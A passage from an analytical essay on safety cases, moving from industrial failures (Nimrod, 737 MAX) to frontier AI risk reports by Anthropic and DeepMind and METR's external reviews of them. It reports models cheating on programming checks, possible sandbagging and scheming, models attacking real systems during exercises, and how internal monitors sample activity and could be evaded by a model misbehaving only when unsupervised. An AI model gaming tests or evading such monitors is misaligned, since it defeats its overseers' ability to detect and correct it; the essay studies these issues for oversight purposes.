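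Greenwell and colleagues combined what they found with five general lists of fallacies into a taxonomy of 33 fallacies in eight groups. Several match the errors behind the accidents. An "unrepresentative sample" is evidence from the wrong setting. "Fallacious composition" means concluding that a whole is safe because its parts are. The Nimrod's engineers made roughly this error when they missed that fuel from one system could reach a hot pipe in another. "Arguing from ignorance" means treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. This inference is legitimate if someone has searched thoroughly for the danger and can describe the search.

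The taxonomy leaves out deliberate deception, which its authors assumed does not occur in safety arguments, and wishful thinking, which they thought nobody would write down. Both omissions are sensible in a guide to reading documents, but the Nimrod safety case suffered from both problems. A list of fallacies can help a reviewer catch bad reasoning in the text, but it can't reveal hazards that the safety case's writers withhold, and it doesn't help a reviewer who never reads the safety case.

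Greenwell and colleagues planned trials to measure whether the taxonomy helps reviewers. Ten years later, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues still described reviewing as manual work that needs expensive expertise, and turned to software for help.

### Does arguing for safety bias the people who do it?

Leveson thinks that the safety case method is part of the problem. In lecture slides from about 2011, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she says that there is always a way to argue that something is safe, whether or not it is. She attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached and to read ambiguous evidence as supporting it. For example, engineers asked to show that a boiler sensor is safe will collect accurate bench readings,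 but nobody has asked them to find the temperature at which it fails.

Some regulators prescribe design features or methods, while others set a goal and let the company argue that it has met it. Leveson explained on the mailing list that she was criticising safety cases written for the second kind of regulator, not reports that document compliance with prescribed rules.

She would not base certification on an argument for safety. Her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the accidents that engineers want to prevent. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including people and managers. They work out which behaviour would be unsafe, such as a controller leaving the burner on when the water is too hot. Then they look for ways this could happen, including ways in which no part breaks. According to the slides, an analysis of a US missile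 defence system found so many routes to an accidental launch, many of them with every component working as intended, that testing and deployment stopped for six months.

Leveson and Thomas argue in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023) that it is no longer feasible to establish the safety of large, complex systems after the design is finished.

Defenders of safety cases reply that bad practice is to blame. In the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave blamed a safety case done badly, and thought a competent one would have saved the aircraft. Leveson misreads the inquiry when she says in her slides that it placed "primary responsibility" for the accident on the use of safety cases. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts much of Leveson's description of current practice, including the confirmation bias, the late start and the paperwork. He proposes to fix it with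 a better process rather than new notation or tools.

Under his method, the authors build the argument one level at a time. For an insulin pump, the first level might divide the claim that the pump is safe into claims about too much insulin, too little insulin and infection. Before adding the next level, they have to look for reasons why this one might be wrong, now or later, and deal with them. They also keep the argument about hazards separate from supporting material such as staff qualifications, so that the hazards stay easy to find. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and the authors update it whenever the system changes.

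This would make it harder to leave a hazard like the Nimrod's H73 open and unexamined. But at least until the independent review, the people looking for objections are still the people who want approval. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

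Other defenders doubt that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. Ladkin asked on the mailing list in 2014 why, if the bias is such a big problem, the FAA's designated engineering representatives, people outside the agency who approve aircraft designs on its behalf, don't suffer from it. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* knew of companies that present the same case for the same equipment in aviation certification and in safety-case proceedings, and saw no systematic difference in how assessors treat it.

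The 737 MAX has since complicated this defence. Boeing assessed MCAS under the FAA's detailed rules, without a safety case of the kind Leveson criticises. It still took the pilots' response for granted, set aside a bad simulator result and had the assessment reviewed by people who depended on the company. So aviation is not immune, as Ladkin's question implied, but these errors can also occur without a safety case. Leveson's point about motive probably applies to anyone who has to get a product approved, whatever form the paperwork takes. Safety cases may still make the bias worse, but one accident under each system is too little evidence to tell.

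### The "risk case"

Haddon-Cave chose the name "risk case" to remind people that such documents are about managing risk, not assuming safety. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* gives his definition, a "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP levels" (as low as reasonably practicable). It also lists his six principles: a risk case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

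The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to slides by Atherton (2014) about the Military Aviation Authority. The new name was one of the four it rejected, and the slides give no reason for this.

Feakins and colleagues treat this as the rejection of a method. They criticise an influential paper on AI safety for suggesting that developers review risk cases alongside safety cases, because Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases. But Atherton lists only the renaming as rejected, and the ministry kept much of the substance. The Military Aviation Authority devotes a chapter of its manual to the pitfalls of safety cases, using the Nimrod safety case as an example.

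The name alone would probably not have achieved much. The definition still requires "confirmation", so a consultant could argue that every risk is as low as practicable just as easily as that the aircraft is safe. A separate case arguing that the system is dangerous is more promising if its author is independent, as a prosecutor is of the defence, and has the time and authority to look for problems.

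### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two long-standing safety case researchers, have tried to make objections part of the safety argument itself. Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and to record what they find.

The safety case method treats reasoning and evidence differently. In a step of reasoning, the supporting claims should guarantee the conclusion. "The sensor is accurate on the bench" and "the valve closes when the sensor signals" do not guarantee that the burner will shut off in time. The missing claim is that the sensor is accurate at every temperature the boiler can reach. Once that claim is written down, somebody can test it and find, for example, that a sensor that stores its temperature in one byte fails at 256 degrees. If the writers leave the claim out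 and call the step "likely", nobody can tell how big the gap is.

Evidence can't guarantee anything, so the authors weigh it. One way is to ask how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

A nail test could be used to check the claim that thermal runaway in an installed 787 battery stays in one cell. With invented percentages, the other cells might survive the test unharmed 95% of the time if the claim is true. If the claim is false, they might still survive 80% of the time when the battery case is not grounded, but only 5% of the time when it is. With an ungrounded case, success is then only about 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so a successful test is almost no evidence for the claim. With a grounded case, success is 19 times as likely. Estimating how often the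 test would succeed if the claim were false forces engineers to imagine being wrong, which confirmation bias discourages.

The people writing the safety case then look for defeaters, which are reasons a step in the argument might be wrong. They investigate every one and either answer it, change the design or the argument, or record it as a remaining doubt small enough to accept. They can stop when they have considered the possibilities so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision.

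A search for defeaters would probably have helped with the 787 battery, by exposing Boeing's unstated assumption that a failure would stay in one cell. It would have done less for the Nimrod, because a search finds only what the searchers know or can imagine, and the people at RAF Kinloss who knew how the aircraft leaked took no part in the safety case. The stopping rule has the same weakness, since a group that knows little will run out of objections early.

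Some researchers propose calculating an overall level of confidence in the argument's conclusion. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed technique gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually show a worked example with a plausible answer rather than testing their technique in an experiment or on past cases.

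### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nobody has shown that the safety case method invites these errors. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". Their judgement carries some weight because all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. They also consider the worry about confirmation bias credible.

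The main study they found, by Rinehart, drew on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. It identified seven claimed benefits, such as more comprehensive coverage than conventional methods and a clearer allocation of responsibility. Many practitioners like safety cases, but that is weak evidence of safety, since the people who worked on the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft were apparently content with it too. Reports on large projects that used safety cases successfully are little more than detailed anecdotes.

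Better evidence is hard to get. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no company will develop the same reactor twice, once with a safety case and once without. Serious accidents are also so rare that a comparison might take decades. Other safety methods, including STPA, have the same problem. The results in Leveson's slides come from the people who developed STPA, and finding more possible causes of an accident doesn't show that a method reduces accidents.

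Habli and colleagues therefore think researchers should compare safety cases with what engineers would otherwise have done, perhaps following a detailed standard for their industry, rather than ask whether safety cases work, because a safety case takes money and attention from other work. They also want researchers to study how safety cases change what engineers do, and to test rival explanations, including unfavourable ones. One possibility is that writing the argument slowly by hand makes engineers understand their system better. If so, software that writes the argument for them would remove that benefit.

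Testing parts of the dispute would take few resources. In the 2014 exchange, a mailing list contributor suggested measuring whether an explicit argument helps or hinders reviewers looking for weaknesses, and how much worse they do if someone first tells them that the system is probably safe. The contributor proposed that the two camps design the experiments together. Seven years later, Habli and colleagues were still calling for this kind of research programme.

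## What do frontier AI developers argue before a model has been used?

AI developers adopted the safety case although nobody had shown that it makes systems safer in the industries it came from. The idea took hold in 2024 through papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. As Feakins and colleagues point out, both papers justified the method by its use in older safety-critical industries. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research topic that year. Its researchers have since published outline arguments for others to build on, including one that a model lacks the skills for serious cyberattacks. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic began to publish risk reports, in which it rates the severe risks from its models and gives its reasons.

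### Four kinds of argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which deals mainly with the model Claude Opus 4.6, contains all four main kinds of argument.

| Argument | Anthropic's example | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability (an inability argument) | Opus 4.6 cannot take over the work of AI researchers | Better tools bring out skills that the testers missed |
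| Safeguards would stop the harm | Filters block help with known chemical and biological weapons | Someone finds a wording that gets past the filters |
| Tests show no harmful tendency | Audits found no consistent dangerous goals | The model behaves better in tests than in use |
| Monitoring would catch it | Software and staff check what the model does inside the company | The monitors miss an action or notice it too late |

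The choice of argument depends on the hazard. Opus 4.6 has extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, so Anthropic does not claim that the model is unable to help with known weapons. The company relies instead on filters that check conversations in real time, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and vetting of users it exempts from the filters. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic does argue that the model is unable to help. It rates that risk as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", the least confident of its four ratings.

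Inability arguments are the simplest. If a model can't do something harmful, it doesn't matter what its users want or whether the filters work. But the argument stops holding once models improve enough, and developers are working to improve them. Anthropic expects arguments about sabotage by AI to rely heavily on inability at first and to need the other kinds of argument later.

The four kinds of argument partly depend on one another. Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 will not sabotage the company's work rests partly on the audits. Anthropic trusts the audits partly because it thinks the model is not capable enough to deceive the auditors, and partly because of its experience with similar earlier models (a continuity argument). A more capable model could therefore weaken several arguments at once, because it would have more dangerous skills and might also be harder to audit and better at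 avoiding the monitors. Growing capability is then a common cause of failure, like the software error that would have shut down all four of the 787's generator control units. Anthropic acknowledges that more capable models may be better at subverting its tests and monitoring.

One advantage of monitoring is that people can attack it and see what gets through. METR's *Updates*, a list of publications by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, includes two such exercises from 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and employees of METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. The attackers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Reading a description of the monitoring would not have revealed these vulnerabilities, though a model might not find the same ones.

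### Could Gemini 2.5 Pro scheme its way to severe harm?

In AI safety, scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way. Their argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use facts about itself and its surroundings.
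- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows. The argument also has some redundancy, because a model that turned out to have one ability would still lack the other. To support the first statement, the researchers compared the model to a company's employees, arguing that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their employer. To support the second, they tested the model on five stealth tasks and eleven situational-awareness tasks.

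In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The team, which included Robin Bloomfield, used Assurance 2.0 and followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system was not safe.

The reviewers could not tell exactly what DeepMind's argument covered. The "model" could be Gemini alone or Gemini with the tools, memory and filters around it. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few research teams or by the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. DeepMind's paper also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. These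 gaps affect how much evidence the argument needs, because a model that can change the software on a billion phones needs less skill to do damage than one that only answers researchers' questions.

The reviewers then looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. The people involved had access to a system where one bad change could do enormous damage, and the usual checks failed.

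Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike outage meets it. Both events were also accidents, while DeepMind's argument is about deliberate harm. A saboteur has to find a damaging change and get it past colleagues who may ask what it is for. Still, the CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample to the unqualified claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It also suggests that a saboteur may need only enough stealth to make a harmful change look like an honest mistake.

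If that is right, the redundancy disappears and the argument depends entirely on Gemini's lack of situational awareness. The reviewers also found this part weak. The sources DeepMind cited supported only the more modest point that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

The reviewers considered the test results moderate evidence that Gemini does not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks them in real use. Two reviewers tried to express these judgements as ratios of probabilities. This made them think harder about the evidence, but they did not find the results directly useful. The team published no numbers in the main text because the estimates were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. DeepMind had also not ruled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

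Even a sound argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities would not stay valid for long. Developers are working to add one of those abilities, situational awareness, because it makes an AI product more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say in advance which observations would invalidate the safety case.

The reviewers judged the argument by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not find out whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. Some of their criticism is therefore harsher than a research paper deserves. They praised DeepMind for publishing both the argument and the tests, and for listing some defeaters itself. But DeepMind did not estimate how serious those defeaters were or explain why it could accept them. The reviewers thought such gaps were typical of the field.

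### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February report also covers the danger that AI takes over research and development. If a model could do most of AI researchers' work, progress might speed up so much that nobody could keep the other risks under control. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe as "very low" because it believed Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 had mostly stopped supporting this claim. The model solved nearly all of one internal set of research tasks, so that set could no longer show what it was unable to do. On another set, Anthropic had chosen 0.6 as the score below which it could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The limit was based on the task designer's judgement, so a score slightly above it doesn't prove that the model matched an entry-level researcher,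 but it does mean that the test could no longer rule this out.

The main remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether the model, with better tools, could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the report, none thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague task for a week by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities.

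METR examined this argument in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, and found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%". Someone who thought the chance was 49% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.
- Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not do the same with employees whose answers implied a low risk.
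- The survey told employees that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. A table heading asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted this person as a "no". METR published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that allowed for the corrections it expected from Anthropic.

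METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The model and the tools have changed a lot since then, so the error may be larger or smaller now, but the result is still a good reason not to base a safety claim mainly on people's impressions.

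Even if the employees were right, the reasoning had a gap, because research could become dangerously fast without being fully automated. This could happen if AI did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only decided what to study. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably correct but wanted an argument for it.

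METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

So a short record of use had filled a gap in the argument, but only after the release, too late for anyone deciding in February whether to release the model. The record is also limited in ways that would matter under the industrial standards. If outside users had automated a whole field, somebody would probably have noticed, so the lack of reports is some evidence that they haven't. It is much weaker evidence about use inside an AI company, where outsiders can't see the results and the best researchers have the most computing power.

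By the next risk report, the inability argument was weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Do AI safety cases come too late?

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers finish a model, test it, and then argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and a bird-strike test is one step among many. A comparable AI safety case would begin before training. It might record that the developer had left material about weapons out of the training data, or had considered whether a new design would make the model's reasoning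 harder to follow.

Feakins and colleagues concede that some of the work they criticise discusses development. Buhl and colleagues mention it briefly, and researchers at the UK institute have suggested a separate safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues dislike this separation because decisions made at one stage affect the others.

Developers can give good reasons for making their safety argument at release rather than before training. An engine's designers choose the shape and material of every blade and can calculate much of what it will do, but the developers of a frontier model choose the data and the training method, then learn what the model can do mainly by testing it. Before training, they could say little about the abilities that matter most. Release is also a natural point for the argument because somebody can still block it.

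This explains why safety arguments have to rely more on tests for AI than for engines. They should still include other evidence, since developers know what they removed from the data and which behaviour they rewarded in training. Anthropic uses some evidence of this kind in its argument about sabotage, which considers what its training gives a model an incentive to do. The company also plans to publish a new risk report every three to six months. The criticism that developers leave out other evidence applies more to DeepMind's argument. Barrett and colleagues made a similar complaint about that argument, pointing out that aviation, nuclear power and medicine never accept product tests alone as sufficient.

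Starting a safety case early also makes it easier to fix the problems it uncovers. The offshore operator that discovered missing shutdown valves while writing its safety case could still install them. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a finished model can add filters or delay the release, but may have to repeat much of the training to remove the ability.

### The terms of outside review

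Both inability arguments looked weaker after outsiders examined them, so it matters what outsiders can see and publish. Barrett and colleagues worked almost entirely from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft.

METR had more access at Anthropic, and the terms changed from one review to the next. Besides the two reviews on automated research, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report.

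| Review in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May | An unpublished supplement and answers to questions | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and the model itself for ten working days | Could edit; METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment, October | Only the internal risk report | Could redact or veto; did neither |
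| Automated research, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data | Could redact; METR could disclose this |

A veto matters even if the company never uses it, because readers see only the reviews the company allowed. Anthropic reduced this problem in the spring by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. A reviewer who knows about the veto may still soften a criticism. METR said in May that it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

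METR also ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

In October Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. They should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

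In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

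In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns against relying on trust. Cotra argues that AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then try the same safety measures, and scientists with no stake in the industry could form their own view. Publication would also help people catch an evaluator as careless as QinetiQ was with the Nimrod safety case.

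Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, since details of how to speed up AI research could increase the risk under review. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's judgement without publishing those details, but the public would still have to trust both evaluators.

In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent auditors or evaluators.

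## Can the record of one AI model support a claim about the next?

Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for about two months when Anthropic introduced a much more capable model. Frontier models rarely stay at the frontier long enough to build up their own record, so developers draw on the records of earlier ones. The continuity argument is that a new model is probably safe because similar earlier models caused no serious harm in use.

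### Anthropic's version of the argument

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would help bring about a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning harmful things a model does on its own, against its developer's intentions. The report rated this risk as very low but not negligible, based partly on the record of the model's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Many customers had used Sonnet 3.7, and it had written code for Anthropic's own research systems.

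In February 2026 Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* set out a fuller version of the argument for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic included the same material in its company-wide report that month. The main fear is a model that consistently pursues a dangerous goal in many different situations and hides it. If Opus 4.5 or an earlier model had done this, the company "would likely expect to have seen warning signs". The argument needs four premises:

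- People used the earlier models so widely, including for important work, that a dangerous goal would have affected what the models did.
- Somebody would have noticed.
- Nobody has in fact seen a serious warning sign.
- The new model resembles the last one in its training and is not dramatically more capable.

Anthropic also uses the record to defend its tests. Its earlier models behaved in use much as they had in testing. Sonnet 3.7, for example, sometimes wrote programs that passed a particular set of checks without solving the problem, both before and after release. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that behave well only during tests, the company would expect to see a difference between their behavior in testing and in use.

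After releasing Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found that the model became less reliable at challenging users' delusions as conversations went on. Its shorter tests before release had not revealed this. The company considered the problem irrelevant to sabotage, which may be right, but the finding shows that the tests could miss a change in behaviour that took time to appear.

Opus 4.5 and earlier models ran or graded some of the tests on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic trusts these models partly because they behaved as expected in use. Their record therefore also supports the new model's test results, and a hidden flaw in Opus 4.5 could mislead the company about both.

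Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can use this argument to declare all future models safe. It also admits that a model might decide that it must not get caught, and keep a clean record by doing nothing suspicious for months. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for current models, because it would expect less skilful models to have tried something similar first and failed.

### From "very low" to "low"

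In April 2026 the fourth premise became harder to defend. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states that capability increased more from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview than between previous releases, so the company gave the continuity argument less weight. It still counted the argument as some evidence, because the parts of development that matter most for a model's goals had changed less. The company rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

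The next rating came in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document that accompanied its release. The card's summary described the risk as low, but the detailed assessment rated it very low, and on 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to match. Seven weeks later the company raised the rating to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it did so because of a series of cybersecurity incidents in which models attacked real systems during what were meant to be exercises.

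| Anthropic's assessment | Model | Risk from misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| June 2026, corrected | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low |
| System card for the 5.1 models | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

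In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) explains that the individual claims in the August report add up to a very low risk, but that Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less sure of them. Anthropic gives the same reason in the system card for the 5.1 models. This is a better response than the Nimrod team's to the burst duct on XV227, because a warning from use led Anthropic to change its conclusion.

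Without numbers, the change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk doubled or that it grew a hundredfold. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic explained that it did not understand the possible routes to a catastrophe well enough to agree on a probability. An outsider also cannot check afterwards whether either rating was right.

### METR's comments

METR agreed with the ratings for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, but had doubts about the role of continuity in both. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says Anthropic did not make clear how much its conclusions depended on continuity and how much on test results or informal experience. METR wanted to know which evidence would change the conclusion if it were wrong.

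The claim that Opus 4 resembled Sonnet 3.7 rested partly on an estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic showed METR the estimate, but METR could not verify it directly. METR's questions also led Anthropic to discover that its training may have put more than negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts, which weakens the premise that somebody would have noticed a dangerous goal.

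METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is more direct about Opus 4.6. Anthropic had told METR privately how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training. METR concluded that the differences were plausibly large enough that Opus 4.5's behaviour could not provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It classed this as a minor issue, meaning one very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

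METR's own tests suggest that behaviour did change between the two models. While measuring how long a task each could complete, METR found that Opus 4.5 cheated in five attempts and Opus 4.6 in 19. The comparison is rough, because METR used different equipment and different checks for cheating. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of attempts, probably over twice as often as its predecessor. Cheating on a programming task is very different from sabotage, but if a behaviour can become twice as frequent from one version to the next, "similar training" does not guarantee similar conduct.

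METR also relied on records of use. It thought Opus 4 might be able to hide misaligned reasoning, but considered this unlikely partly because of experience with previous models. It added that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That public use is direct evidence about Opus 4.6, so it doesn't depend on any similarity to Opus 4.5.

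### Would the record count as proven in use?

The industrial standards require the same version, a similar setting, enough use, and conditions in which people would have noticed and recorded failures. AI developers do not claim to meet these standards, but the four requirements show which parts of the continuity argument are weak.

A new model is never the same version as its predecessor. Under ISO 26262, even a program rebuilt after a trivial change is a different component, and Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in both scale and training. The continuity argument is therefore that Anthropic's training method has not yet produced a model with dangerous goals, so it probably didn't this time. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a method that has succeeded ten times out of ten still has a one in 12 chance (about 8%) of failing the next time, if an assessor knows nothing else about it. Anthropic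 does have other evidence about its models, and any claim that the risk is much lower than 8% has to rest on that evidence.

The setting changes too, because people give more capable models more to do. Anthropic's employees used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model. Anthropic at first gave it to only a few outside customers, and for that reason left harm through external use out of the assessment. The record from this restricted period could provide little evidence about open release. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone, it acknowledged that this opened new pathways to harm. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so even two products built on one model can have different operational profiles.

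Anthropic also knows less about how governments and other AI developers use its models. In the 2025 pilot, one of the company's conditions was that no other major developer was using Claude on a large scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. Anthropic dropped this condition for Opus 4.6, and METR wanted it restored.

Failure reporting may be the weakest point. In February, Anthropic described how it monitors Claude Code, the tool its employees most often use to let a model act directly on their systems. For more than 90% of employees, a supervising model examined at least 10% of the code edits and commands. The true coverage was higher, because the supervising model also looked at earlier steps of the same task. The supervising model raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model removed the common false alarms, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher reviewed the summaries and about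 20 full transcripts.

In a pilot test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks. Anthropic had not tested the second model, which could discard a correct alarm, or evaluated how well its follow-up investigations detect a misaligned model. METR recommended raising the supervisor's coverage from 10% to nearly 100%, and had already asked for a better record of incidents in 2025.

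The company would also hear from employees who notice odd behaviour, customers who complain, and outside researchers who look for misaligned goals. These reports would probably expose a model that does something blatant, but they are unlikely to expose one that subtly spoils an experiment.

Two discoveries in 2026 gave reason to doubt that Anthropic would have noticed every failure. thezvi points out that models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 test runs, which Anthropic discovered only when it reviewed old records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes another gap, which lasted eleven months. A lack of alarms is therefore evidence of safety only for the places and times in which a failure could have set one off.

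### How much use would be enough?

Suppose that a model has completed a million tasks without a severe event, that nobody missed one, and that its successor is identical. By the formula for failure-free operation, this record gives 95% confidence that severe events happen in no more than about three tasks per million. If people then give the successor a billion tasks, the same bound allows

3 / 1,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 3,000

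severe events. This doesn't mean that 3,000 events are likely. The true rate may be zero, but the record cannot show that.

A longer record helps less if use grows along with it. A record with no failures, however long, is still compatible with about three failures in an equal amount of future use. That may be tolerable if a failure means deleting somebody's files, but not if it means a catastrophe. The earlier model would need to complete three billion tasks without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a billion tasks.

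Most tasks also offer no chance to do serious harm. If only one in 10,000 does, the million tasks contained just 100 opportunities, and the record shows only that the model misuses fewer than about 3% of them. If the successor gets broader access, so that one task in 1,000 offers such an opportunity, the same 3% limit allows up to 30,000 severe events in a billion tasks. That is ten times as many as with the old access, although the model itself has not changed.

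Missed failures also raise the bound. If the company would notice only one in ten severe events, a million tasks with no known event provide no more evidence than 100,000 fully observed tasks, so the bound is ten times higher.

All these figures depend on failures being independent. They may not be, because every copy of a model has the same training and could respond to the same trigger. A model that misbehaves only when it classifies a task as unsupervised with high confidence might complete a million supervised tasks perfectly and then fail many unsupervised ones in quick succession.

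### When can a developer skip a full assessment?

Developers change their models far more often than they write risk reports, so they need a rule for which changes the old assessment still covers. Anthropic published rules for this with the Opus 4.6 assessment. Under them, an assessment still covers a model after a small "patch" if the patch used less than 5% of the computation that went into the model's fine-tuning (the later stage of training, which shapes its behaviour) and Anthropic has good reason to expect no substantial change in the relevant behaviour. For a larger change, Anthropic would repeat at least part of its tests.

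The second condition is more important, because Anthropic itself warns that small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect a model's goals. The 5% limit measures only how much training went into a change, so a change within the limit could still have a large effect. In the 737 MAX, too, the important question was what the new software could do with an old sensor, regardless of the software's size.

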